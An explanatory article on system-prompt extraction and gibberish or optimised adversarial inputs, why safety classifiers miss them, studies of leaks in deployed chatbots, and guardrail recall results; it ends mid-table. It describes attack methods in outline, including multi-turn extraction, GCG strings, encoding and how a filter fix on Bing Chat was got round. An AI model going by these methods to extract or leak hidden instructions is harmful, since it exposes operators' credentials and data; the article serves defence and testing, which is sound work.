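# System-prompt extraction and gibberish inputs: why LLM guardrails miss them, and how to test and repair a guardrail

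## What a guardrail is, and two kinds of input that trouble it

A guardrail is a program that checks the text going into a language model, the text coming out of it, or both, and blocks what the operator does not want. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways past that training, so a guardrail adds a layer of protection outside the model. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 such defences, ranging from a word-counting classifier that needs very little compute to large language models that check each prompt before another model answers it.

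Most safety classifiers were trained on natural unsafe content, meaning readable text about a harmful subject, such as a threat or a question about making a weapon. Extraction requests and gibberish inputs look quite different, and either can get through a guardrail that does well on ordinary harmful text. An extraction request is a message meant to make a chatbot disclose the hidden instructions its operator gave it. A gibberish input is text that has no meaning to a human reader.

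### The path of a request

A system prompt is a set of developer-written instructions that an application places before the user's message and normally hides from the user. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), it defines the model's role, safety policies, answer format and limits on tool use. For example, the system prompt for an airline's customer-service chatbot might give the chatbot a name, tell it to keep to travel questions and set out when it may offer a refund.

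A passenger asks whether a guitar is allowed in the cabin. The application first sends the question to an input filter, which finds no problem. It then combines the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new question, and perhaps the baggage rules from a database, and sends them to the target model (the language model that will answer). The target model writes an answer, and an output filter checks it before the passenger sees it. If either filter had flagged a problem, the passenger would have seen a standard refusal instead. An operator can also run just one of the filters.

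An input filter can stop a request before the target model responds, but it has to judge what the answer might be from the request alone. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own input-side detector, which picks up behaviour associated with extraction but cannot tell whether the target model has disclosed anything. An output filter receives the answer, and can compare it with the system prompt if the operator provides a copy.

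The system prompt itself is a third place to put a defence. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a company that sells security testing, sort defences in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* into those that act before the input, in the prompt and after the response. A line in the system prompt telling the model to keep its instructions confidential belongs in the prompt group. It is not a guardrail in the sense used here, because it works only if the target model follows it. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit body that publishes lists of software risks, recommends using an independent system to inspect the output, because training a model not to reveal its system prompt does not guarantee that it never will.

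### From text to a decision

The main part of most guardrails is a classifier, a model that scores a text for belonging to a class such as "unsafe". It first splits the text into tokens, the individual units it processes. The simplest classifier in the benchmark by Zizzo and colleagues, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), lowercases the prompt and treats every word and punctuation mark as a token. It then classifies the prompt from the individual tokens, ignoring their order. Classifiers built on neural networks such as BERT and DeBERTa usually split rarer words into pieces, and they consider the tokens around each piece.

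The classifier computes its score from the tokens. The detector that Nayan and colleagues built on DeBERTa outputs the estimated probability that a request is an extraction attempt. Other classifiers produce several scores. The version of OpenAI's moderation service in the benchmark returned one for each of 11 categories of harmful content, and Zizzo and colleagues used the highest score to judge the whole prompt. Meta's Llama Guard 2 labels a prompt "safe" or "unsafe".

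The guardrail blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so the result has to be described with two numbers. Recall is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The table gives the counts for Llama Guard 2 on the main test set of Zizzo and colleagues. The counts are calculated from the rates they report, so rounding may have shifted a count by one or two.

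| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,352 | 492 | 1,844 |
| Harmless prompts | 77 | 9,466 | 9,543 |

Recall here is 1,352 divided by 1,844, or 73.3%. The false positive rate is 77 divided by 9,543, or 0.8%. Almost all of a real service's traffic is harmless, so even this low rate affects many messages. At the same rate, a chatbot that receives a million harmless messages a day would turn away about 8,000 of them.

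The results for OpenAI's moderation service show how much the threshold can matter. The service scores a random attack from the test set higher than a random harmless prompt about 86% of the time, but at the benchmark's threshold it flagged only 17.1% of the attacks. The final decisions left much of the information in the scores unused. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also produced more false positives, and operators can find out how many more only by measuring on their own traffic.

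### Requests for the system prompt

Some extraction requests ask the chatbot directly for its instructions. Others disguise the request as a different task, or spread it over several messages that each look innocent. A successful request produces a leak, which is the disclosure of all or part of the system prompt, word for word or in paraphrase. Nayan and colleagues count it as a leak even if the attacker has to piece the prompt together from several answers.

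Writers often discuss extraction together with prompt injection and jailbreaking, and the three overlap. Prompt injection is an attempt to override the application's instructions, and jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety restrictions. Extraction is aimed only at getting the text of the hidden instructions, and may or may not require the other two. If the airline's system prompt has no rule about secrecy, a passenger may get the prompt just by asking, without overriding any instructions or breaking any safety rule. If it has such a rule, the passenger has to get the model to ignore it, and the same message is then both an injection and an extraction request. Injection can also happen without extraction, as when someone makes a translation bot write a slogan instead of a translation.

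Researchers disagree on how prompt leaking, prompt injection and jailbreaking relate. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, classes "prompt leaking" as one of two forms of prompt injection. The other is "goal hijacking", in which the attacker gives the model a new task. In the survey's definitions, a jailbreak disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, while an injection disguises the user's text as an instruction from the system. Zizzo and colleagues instead treat jailbreaks as one route to prompt injection. These differences matter when choosing a guardrail, because a product sold as a "jailbreak detector" may have been trained on very few extraction requests. Nayan and colleagues keep the attacker's aims separate for a related reason, which is that an attack that achieves one aim does not necessarily achieve another.

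### How prompt leaking came to notice

The technique became public in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, drop the task an application had set it and do something else. Within days, a Twitter bot that promoted remote work had posted its own initial instructions, The Decoder reported. The British programmer Simon Willison named the weakness "prompt injection". According to The Decoder, the blogger Shawn Wang used prompt injection to expose the prompts behind the writing assistant Notion AI.

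Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first systematic measurements that November, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They wrote a program that assembled simple attacks from interchangeable parts, and ran the attacks against GPT-3 with 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Goal hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts and prompt leaking in up to 23.6%. The success rate for leaking ranged from 2.9% to 23.6% across the three phrasings they tried, so a tester who tried only the weakest phrasing would have thought the problem minor. These figures are for a model that is now several generations old, tested on sample prompts and not live products, but they did establish that an attacker needed no special skill.

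Three months later, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, extracted the system prompt of a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat search assistant. Microsoft presented the assistant on 7 February 2023, and by the next day Liu had got it to print the prompt. The prompt gave the assistant the codename Sydney and told it not to disclose that name. In the passage that Willison (2023) quoted, it also told the assistant to decline any question about its rules, which included Liu's request, because they are "confidential and permanent".

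Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023) explains why that instruction offered so little protection. The model processed the whole conversation, including the operator's rules and the user's message, as a single document and predicted how it would continue. Nothing outside the model enforced the priority of the rules over the message.

Language models also invent things, so at first nobody outside Microsoft could be sure the text was real. On the Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method, which made invention unlikely, and the following week Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the prompt was genuine. Liu's original request had stopped working by the Friday. He guessed that Microsoft had done little more than adjust a content filter, and he soon recovered the prompt by another route,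 so the change had blocked one request without fixing the weakness.

Snapchat's My AI chatbot leaked its prompt in the same year, according to Deep and colleagues. OWASP added system prompt leakage to the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition renamed the entry "hidden context exposure" to cover any text that an attacker can extract from the model but the operator did not intend users to see. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives system prompts, developer instructions, policy text and descriptions of the tools a model can call as examples. The change reflects how applications have grown, since an assistant that can search a database or send an email has far more hidden text than Bing Chat's page of rules.

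### Text that looks meaningless

"Gibberish" can mean several kinds of input that a guardrail should treat differently. The simplest is a random string, such as text from keys pressed at random or from a file decoded incorrectly. Nobody designed it, it has no message, and much of it reaches a chatbot by accident.

An optimised string may look just as senseless, but a program has found it by searching for tokens that push a particular language model towards a response its developers tried to prevent. The best-known method is called GCG. Zizzo and colleagues included 520 GCG prompts in their datasets, with strings computed against Vicuna 13B, an open model. Each prompt adds the string to a harmful question in plain English. A guardrail can therefore flag the prompt because of the readable question, so a good result on GCG prompts does not show that it would flag the string alone.

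Encoded or misspelt text is not gibberish as defined above, because it still carries a message. Anyone who knows Morse code can read a shopping list written in it, and a note with half its vowels missing is readable without any special knowledge. Such text is relevant here because it looks like gibberish to a filter, and because Nayan and colleagues list encoding among the techniques that attackers have used in extraction attempts. A language model that has seen enough Morse code in training may be able to decode a message that a small classifier beside it cannot.

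Changing a few characters affects these kinds of text differently. It often ruins an optimised string, and a defence called SmoothLLM relies on this by randomly altering several copies of a prompt so that the string stops working and the model goes back to refusing. A misspelt sentence is still readable after a few more misspellings, and altering a random string makes no difference because it had no effect to begin with.

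Many filters for such text use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence of tokens is according to a language model. Gibberish usually scores higher than ordinary sentences. But perplexity only measures how unusual a text is, so it can't distinguish random keystrokes from an attack string produced by an optimiser. A customer's typing errors also raise it.

### The gap in what a filter has learned

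Distribution shift occurs when the texts a classifier receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Both kinds of input are examples of it for a classifier trained on unsafe content written in natural language. An extraction request is usually readable and often polite, and its subject, a chatbot's instructions, is not harmful, while a gibberish input has no subject.

An overall recall figure can hide the problem. Zizzo and colleagues trained and tested their own classifiers on attack datasets totalling about 9,500 prompts, of which 57 come from the one dataset devoted to prompt extraction. A guardrail could miss all 57 and its overall recall would barely change. Its operator would see a high score and a filter that reliably stops questions about weapons, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. Why does a filter that recognises a plainly harmful request let through a polite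 question about its operator's instructions, or a line of unreadable symbols?

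## Deciding what a leaked system prompt would cost

The harm done when a filter misses an extraction request depends on what the system prompt contains. A leak might show a competitor how a chatbot greets its customers, or it might give a stranger a working password. It makes sense for an operator to read its prompt line by line before choosing a guardrail, because some lines need no protection and others shouldn't be in the prompt at all.

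### Leaks in 1,200 applications

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often deployed applications leak their system prompts and what the leaked prompts contain. It sampled 200 applications, stratified by popularity, function and category, from each of six commercial platforms for building and sharing chatbots: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. Applications on the GPT Store and Poe consist mostly of a system prompt, while the other four platforms also let developers add tools and multi-step workflows.

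The researchers collected extraction requests that security communities had published. They sent each request to each application ten times, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. They used only the public chat interface and knew nothing about the system prompts in advance, so the results show what an outsider could obtain.

Deciding whether an answer contained the real prompt was harder, because the developers had not published their prompts. If a developer had given contact details, the researchers sent them the output and asked whether it was genuine. Otherwise, they checked whether at least seven of the ten answers to the same request contained suspected prompt text with the same meaning. If so, two researchers reviewed the logs separately, and the case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

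By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (88.7%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. The paper does not reveal which platform had which rate. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a similar result from Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who judged 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to extraction.

The consistency check can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model may generate the same plausible but false instructions ten times, especially when the application's name and purpose suggest what they would be, and two reviewers could then agree that they are genuine. The seven-in-ten rule also discards leaks that happen only occasionally, although an attacker needs only one. The researchers contacted 368 developers, not all of whom will have replied, so most of the 1,064 verdicts probably rest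 on the consistency check alone. An operator testing its own application has the true prompt and can compare the model's output with it directly.

About 52% of the applications that leaked, or about 553, had an instruction in the prompt not to disclose it. We can't tell how much the instruction helps without knowing how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had it. But even if all 136 did, about 80% of the applications with the instruction still leaked.

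### What the prompts contained

The table shows what Yang and colleagues found in the leaked prompts. The application counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and one prompt can appear in several rows.

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share | Applications (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as which tools the application calls | 5.1% | 54 |
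| Text from private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developer's personal data, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys to other services | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the model against attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

The last five rows add up to 15.1%, so at least about 85% of the leaked prompts contained task logic and nothing else on the list. For most of these developers, a leak meant that someone could copy their chatbot, while a small minority had more serious losses.

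One of that minority was a popular travel-planning application. Its developer had put a key for Amap, a Chinese map service, into the system prompt so that the model could plan routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt also got the key and could have used Amap on the developer's account.

Leaked workflow details can help an attacker even when they include no key. Yang and colleagues cite a reported weakness in the coding assistant Windsurf, where knowing the prompt could help an attacker misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain private configuration files. The internal defence rules came mainly from one platform and described how its underlying model recognises and refuses attacks, so exposing them could also help attackers target other applications that use the same model.

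### How vendors and developers responded

The researchers reported the leaks to all six platforms, which all acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu classified the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability and gave the researchers some recognition through their bug bounty programmes. The other four recognised the risk but assigned no severity. OpenAI states in its public policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly. When Yang and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still waiting to hear what the platforms would change.

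Many of the developers who replied were surprised because they had expected the prompt to stay private. Some then removed personal information or cancelled exposed credentials, and the developer of the travel planner invalidated the Amap key. These fixes reduced the harm a leak could do, although the prompts remained just as easy to extract. Developers can make such fixes without waiting for the platform or a better model.

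### Is the prompt a secret?

The vendors' different ratings reflect a wider disagreement about whether the text of a system prompt deserves protection.

Yang and colleagues regard the system prompt as a critical form of intellectual property. They compare it to the core logic of an ordinary program, and the language model to the general-purpose machine that runs the program. The comparison fits the GPT Store well, where OpenAI supplies the model and the chat window, and the developer's prompt turns them into a Latin tutor or a recipe planner. A person who obtains the prompt can rebuild much of the product without having to write and test a prompt of their own.

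OWASP takes the opposite view in its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage. It says that developers should not treat the prompt as a secret or a security control, and that the real risk comes from what they have stored in the prompt or relied on it to enforce, rather than from disclosure of the wording. One of the entry's examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If only the model enforces the limit, a customer can exceed it by persuading the model to ignore it, but if the bank's payment system checks every transaction, a customer who extracts the prompt learns only a figure that the bank could have made public.

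OWASP also argues that secrecy would not last, because people can work out many of the rules from the application's responses even if the exact wording never leaks. Researchers have developed a technique for this called prompt stealing, which reconstructs a prompt from an application's inputs and outputs. Yang and colleagues say that it mainly allows imitation. This weakens the case for guarding the prompt as intellectual property, because a competitor could still copy the product even if a guardrail blocked every leak. The guardrail would make copying slower and less exact, though, and some businesses may find that worth paying for.

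The 2026 edition extended the entry from system prompts to all hidden context. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a company that sells application security tools, quotes the edition's advice to assume that attackers can discover this context. The edition ranks hidden context exposure eighth of ten risks. OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on a collection of real incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the entry describes exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. For instance, someone who knows the names of an application's tools can write a more precise prompt injection.

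The severity of a leak therefore varies with the application. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page for developers, rates a leak "informational", the lowest level, if the hidden text contains no secrets and no logic that matters for security. It rates a leak critical if the text contains credentials, or if the application relies on secrecy to control who can do what and an attacker can use the leak to take data or gain privileges in a connected system. Two applications that fail the same extraction test may therefore need quite different responses.

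There is little dispute about credentials. Yang and colleagues call leaked access secrets the most severe category they found, and OWASP says they should never have been in the prompt. Serpa and colleagues found that 296 of 363 audited models disclosed, at least once, a secret that the system prompt instructed them to protect. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, said in the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement of the 2026 edition that security should start by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and should limit what the system can access, decide and do.

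The two sides still disagree about task logic, partly because they are answering different questions. OWASP asks whether an attacker can do damage with the prompt, while a developer who sells a chatbot also asks whether a competitor can profit from it. A developer can follow OWASP's advice when designing the application and still add a guardrail to discourage copying.

### Developers that publish their prompts

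Some developers publish their system prompts. On 26 August 2024, Anthropic released the prompts for the chat versions of Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2024), in *26th August 2024*, noted that the company had put them in its documentation and promised to update them. Anthropic's *Release Notes* still have a section for the default prompts of its web and mobile applications.

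According to ITPro, Anthropic said it wanted to demystify how its models work in practice. Alastair Paterson, head of the data protection company Harmonic Security, told ITPro that Anthropic probably also wanted to present itself as the market leader in transparency and responsible governance. Willison saw a practical benefit for users, since a published prompt can serve as documentation that the provider never wrote elsewhere.

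SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* gave the usual reason for secrecy, and called it a good one: malicious users who can read the instructions may find ways around them. That reason holds only if the instructions are meant to enforce security, which OWASP warns against. Many providers can no longer keep their prompts secret anyway. Serpa and colleagues describe public collections that contain the extracted prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products.

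Anthropic loses little by publishing its system prompts, because a competitor with the prompts still doesn't have Claude. A developer on the GPT Store has more to lose, because its competitors can use the same model. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own chat products and, according to Dataconomy (2024), do not affect the API, which other companies use to build on the model. Those companies write their own prompts and can keep them private.

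### Sorting a travel assistant's prompt

Suppose a travel agency runs an assistant that plans trips, books hotels and handles refunds. Over a year, several employees have added lines to its system prompt. For each line, the agency asks what a stranger could do after reading it.

| Line in the prompt | What a stranger could do with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name, tone and answer format | Nothing, since every customer sees them | May be public |
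| The cancellation rules from the agency's website | Nothing | May be public |
| A detailed method for planning an itinerary | Build a similar assistant | Unwelcome to lose |
| An instruction to suggest partner hotels first | Embarrass the agency | Unwelcome to lose |
| Descriptions of the booking tools | Aim an attack more precisely | Unwelcome to lose; shorten |
| A limit of €200 on refunds without staff approval | Try to talk the model into a larger refund | Enforce in code |
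| A rule that staff may see any customer's booking | Pretend to be staff | Enforce in code |
| The prices that hotels charge the agency | Work out the agency's profit on each booking | Remove; calculate prices in code |
| The key for a map service | Use the service at the agency's expense | Move to a credential store |
| A developer's name and mobile number | Call the developer at home | Delete |

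The refund limit is an example of a rule that code can enforce. When a customer asks for €350 back, the model calls the refund function with the booking number and the amount. The function checks that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer, finds that €350 exceeds the €200 limit, and sends the case to an employee. It does this even if the customer has manipulated the model. The prompt can still mention the limit so that the assistant can explain the delay, and leaking that line then does almost no harm. For the staff rule, the login system should likewise establish who is staff, because a customer can type anything into the chat.

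The map key should never reach the model. The model only has to supply the start and destination. The application's code can then fetch the key from a credential store, a protected service for passwords and keys, add it to the route request and return the route to the model. The agency should also cancel the old key and issue a new one, because anyone who had already extracted the prompt could still use the old one.

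It's easier to make a mistake with the hotel prices. If the agency moved them from the system prompt to a document that the application looks up during the conversation, the model would still read them and might disclose them. It's safer for the booking system to calculate the final price and give the model only that.

The tool descriptions have to stay because the model needs them to make a booking. SecureFlag advises showing the model only the tools and parameters each task requires, and leaving hints about roles and permissions out of the descriptions. If the agency would be embarrassed to see the line about partner hotels published, it might decide that it should tell customers about it anyway.

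After this work, the guardrail only has to protect the itinerary method, the hotel preference and the tool descriptions. The agency can weigh their value against the harm of turning customers away. A filter with Llama Guard 2's false positive rate would refuse about 400 of every 50,000 harmless messages. If the agency decides that protecting the itinerary method is not worth those refusals, it could have the filter log suspected extraction requests without blocking them, and rate-limit users who send many. SecureFlag recommends both measures, because someone who keeps asking for the prompt may be preparing another attack.

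## Why classifiers miss requests for the system prompt

After the travel agency has tidied its system prompt, its guardrail still has to catch requests for the remaining lines. An ordinary safety classifier may miss these requests for several reasons, starting with how it was trained.

### A request with no harmful subject

A classifier learns from texts that a person or another model has labelled safe or unsafe. Training adjusts the classifier to bring its score for each text closer to the label, so the score comes to rise with whatever features distinguish the unsafe texts from the safe ones. If the unsafe texts were all natural unsafe content, those features are mostly signs of a harmful subject, such as weapons or self-harm.

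An extraction request has no such subject. The user asks for instructions, as someone might ask for the instructions to a board game or a washing machine. The classifier gives the request a low score, which is correct by the standard it learned.

Lowering the threshold helps only if extraction requests score higher than most ordinary messages. Suppose an extraction request scores 0.02 and half of the agency's ordinary messages score at least that high. Any threshold low enough to catch the request would also block at least half of those ordinary messages.

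The harm from a leak also depends on the operator, whereas instructions for a bomb are dangerous whichever chatbot gives them. A company that sells one classifier to thousands of operators can't tell from a request whether the operator would mind a leak. DARWIN-Guard, a guard model described in *DARWIN* (2026), uses a policy under which a query is safe if it contains neither prohibited content nor anything that could lead to it. The guard receives the policy and the query but not the operator's system prompt, so it can't check whether a truthful answer would reveal something the operator wants to protect.

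### What the label lists leave out

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 14 categories on which Meta trained Llama Guard 3. None covers system-prompt extraction, though they range from violent crimes and hate to elections and the abuse of code interpreters. "Privacy" and "intellectual property" come closest. But the short definitions in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of guardrails for images and text, limit privacy to sensitive personal information and intellectual property to the rights of third parties. The classifier learned the intellectual property category from examples. If those were about pirated songs and copied novels, arguing that the operator is also a third party would not change the score.

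*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and policy frameworks, and sorted them by what each one defines. All 14 Llama Guard categories, which are the same in versions 3 and 4, define content that the model must not produce, and none is defined by the user's intent. The audit was about children's safety, but its main example shows the same problem as extraction, where a guard can do well on every category it has and still have none for the event in question. Llama Guard lists child abuse as a kind of violence that a response must not enable or endorse, but no system in the audit had a category for a child telling a chatbot that someone is abusing them.

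A category missing from the list can also be missing from the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training texts are generated from a taxonomy, and notes that their coverage can be no finer than the taxonomy. With this method, a category left out of the taxonomy gets no examples of its own.

Some developers deliberately exclude prompt injections and jailbreaks from what their classifiers detect. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) presents a small classifier with seven categories, derived mainly from 12 hazards in a standard published by the industry consortium MLCommons. It treats the detection of these attacks as "a separate research line" that needs its own taxonomy and models. This division is sensible, but an operator who installs only a classifier of this kind has no protection against prompt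 injections and jailbreaks.

Other guards do have a category for attacks. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine categories, including "Jailbreak". *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used that category to look for prompt injections because jailbreaks and prompt injections are closely related. An extraction request that tries to get around a secrecy rule might also fall under it, but if a chatbot has no such rule, simply asking for its system prompt breaks no rule. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the guard can also label a text "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Strict mode can block more borderline cases, but it does not add a category for extraction.

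Meta's *Prompt Attacks and Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes Prompt Guard 2 as a classifier that detects two kinds of attack, prompt injections and jailbreaks. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the documentation for the smaller of its two versions, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. A passenger who simply asks the airline's chatbot for its instructions isn't trying to override them, so "benign" is the correct label by Meta's definition, even though the operator would count the result as a miss.

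*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives extraction its own label. Its guard model has 14 categories of harm, none of them about extraction, and a separate list of 11 attack strategies. One of these is "System Prompt Exfiltration", defined as attempts to extract the hidden system prompt or the model's internal configuration. The guard model receives the label names as input along with the text it has to judge. It scores each strategy separately between 0 and 1, and assigns every strategy that scores at least 0.5.

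A model can have a label in its list without having learned it well. Zaratiana and colleagues started with WildGuardTrain, a public dataset in which people had marked each prompt safe or unsafe. They had GPT-4.1 choose a strategy label for each unsafe prompt and labeled every safe prompt "benign". If an annotator had judged a polite extraction request to be safe, the model was trained to treat it as benign. They describe the strategy labels as weak supervision and report no recall for the exfiltration label.

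The default verdict also does not use the strategies. Zaratiana and colleagues tested several rules for combining the model's outputs. They used five benchmarks of harmful prompts and measured the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A rule that used the safe-or-unsafe score and the harm categories averaged 87.7. Adding the strategies caught more attacks but caused more false alarms, and the average fell to 87.3, so they left the strategies out. This was a reasonable choice for harmful prompts, but the benchmarks were not designed to measure extraction. An operator who wants the exfiltration label to block prompts needs a rule that uses it.

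| Guard | Labels | Where an extraction request could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 14 hazards | Nowhere |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 kinds of unsafe content, and jailbreak | Jailbreak, if it tries to defeat a rule |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Benign or malicious | Malicious, if it explicitly overrides instructions |
| GLiGuard | 14 harms and 11 attack strategies | System Prompt Exfiltration, which the default verdict ignores |

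Operators can add a category to some guards. Meta lets them rewrite the category descriptions given to Llama Guard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard labels texts according to whatever policy it is given. However, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guard that has a built-in policy, warns that changing the policy requires new validation and may require further tuning.

### The same question from customers and attackers

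Even a guard with the right label and many good examples of it has to separate extraction requests from ordinary users' questions about an assistant. A customer might ask a travel assistant what it can do, which rules it follows for refunds, or why it keeps suggesting the same hotels. Some extraction requests use almost the same words.

In the extreme case, attackers and customers send identical messages. Suppose 990 customers ask the assistant about its instructions to learn how it can help them, and 10 attackers ask the same question hoping to copy the prompt. An input classifier that reads only the message gives all 1,000 the same score. If the guardrail blocks the question, it stops the 10 attackers but also turns away the 990 customers, so 99% of its blocks are wrong. If it allows the question, it misses all 10 attackers. A larger model or more training data would not help, because nothing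 in the text distinguishes the two groups.

The best possible classifier would score this question at 0.01, the true probability that the sender is an attacker. The operator would still have to decide whether to block it. Blocking the question prevents at most 10 leaks and causes 990 refusals of legitimate users, so it makes sense only if a leak does more than 99 times as much harm as a refusal. That might have been true while the agency's prompt contained a key for the map service. It is much less likely once the prompt contains only an itinerary method and some tool descriptions.

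Shared wording also limits recall. If 40 of every 100 extraction requests contain wording that customers use just as often, an operator who won't block that wording can catch at most 60.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) makes the same argument about typed commands to industrial machines, where the safety of a command can depend on the machine's state. If identical inputs need opposite answers in two cases, a model cannot get both right from the input alone. The study proposes an audit in which the tester first records what information determines the right answer and what the model receives. The tester then adds the missing information, swaps it between the two cases and checks whether the model's answers change to match. A chatbot operator could do this by sending a guardrail the same question after two conversations, one innocent and one full of attempts to obtain the prompt.

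The study also distinguishes detecting a claim from verifying it. A classifier may recognise that a command mentions an approval, but this doesn't show that anyone gave it. The agency has the same problem when someone claims to work there and to need the system prompt to fix a fault.

Better training examples can still help, because few extraction requests will match a customer's question word for word. HaloGuard's training data, for instance, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic, vocabulary or form and differ only in intent. Such pairs can teach a classifier to notice small differences in wording, as long as the wording reflects the intent in some way.

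Without enough of these pairs, a classifier may learn to react to single phrases. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed GLiGuard's errors and found that it flagged prompts telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, even when the rest was harmless. One such prompt went on to ask the model to play an experienced marketer. A classifier that relies on a familiar phrase could also miss a request for the system prompt that doesn't use it.

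### An aim that shows only across several messages

An attacker can also split an extraction attempt across several messages. Nayan and colleagues give the example of a user who first asks about an assistant's guidelines and later asks for more precise wording. A customer might send either message, and the second looks like a normal request for clarification. The purpose becomes clearer only when someone reads the messages together.

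Many classifiers do not assess the messages in a conversation together. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes Meta's classifier as labelling a single prompt string. DARWIN-Guard's instructions limit its assessment to the user's last query. GLiGuard has a label called "Multi-Step Attack", defined as gradual escalation over several turns, but it classifies each prompt separately, so it could recognise such an attack only if one message revealed the other steps.

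GLiGuard also makes errors when the label depends on context that the classifier doesn't receive. In one benchmark, annotators read whole conversations and marked fragments of them unsafe, including a message that only asked whether the other party was doing well. GLiGuard classified that message as safe. Zaratiana and colleagues argue that nobody could classify these fragments correctly without the surrounding conversation, so they attribute these errors to the benchmark.

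Nayan and colleagues measured the effect for extraction. Their system combines a classifier for single messages, trained on extraction requests, with a component that compares the messages in a session. They tested it on attack queries mixed into three sets of ordinary conversations. The classifier alone caught 69% of the attack queries, while the full system caught almost all of them. The classifier also flagged 18.3% of the harmless messages in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, but only 1.9% of those in another set, ChatAlpaca. Real conversations may contain more questions that resemble extraction requests. Some of the flagged WildChat messages may also have been extraction attempts that the test counted as harmless.

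The classifier may have missed the other 31% of attacks because it had not learned their style, so this result does not prove that they were undetectable in single messages. In a separate test with other collections of attack prompts, the same kind of single-message detector caught at least 95%. The component that reads the history also looks for groups of similar messages. These groups can reveal that someone keeps rephrasing a request, but not what the messages mean together. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that some extraction attempts succeed with one message, and that the messages in a series of attempts may differ in meaning.

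### What detectors caught in tests

Yang and colleagues tested whether DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector from 2025, could also find extraction requests. DataSentinel was designed to recognise text containing injected instructions that would hijack a model's task. The team ran the published version, without retraining it, on the 600 extraction requests in LeakBench, their benchmark for comparing defences. The requests came from online security communities, earlier research and an automated search method. DataSentinel caught 38.3% of them and classified the rest as benign.

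Yang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the two tasks. Most defences against prompt injection assume that the user is the victim, as when a web page contains hidden instructions for the user's assistant. In extraction, the user is the attacker, and the request may contain no hijacking instruction. Two of the four missed requests printed in the paper fit this explanation because they only ask the model to repeat earlier text. A third tells the model to bypass earlier prompts, so the mismatch can't explain every miss. The researchers report no false positive rate for this test, so it is hard to say whether a more sensitive setting would have been practical.

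General-purpose attack detectors did better on some requests. In October 2026, Nayan and colleagues published a comparison of their own system with Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from Protect AI. They took attack queries from four earlier projects and mixed each set into five collections of harmless prompts. The table gives the lowest and highest recall across the five mixtures.

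| Source of the attack queries | Method | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeated paraphrasing | 94.5–96.9% | 92.0–96.4% |
| PromptFuzz | Automatic variation of prompts | 91.0–94.7% | 92.8–94.5% |
| PLeak | Search by an optimiser | 56.7–57.4% | 77.3–78.5% |
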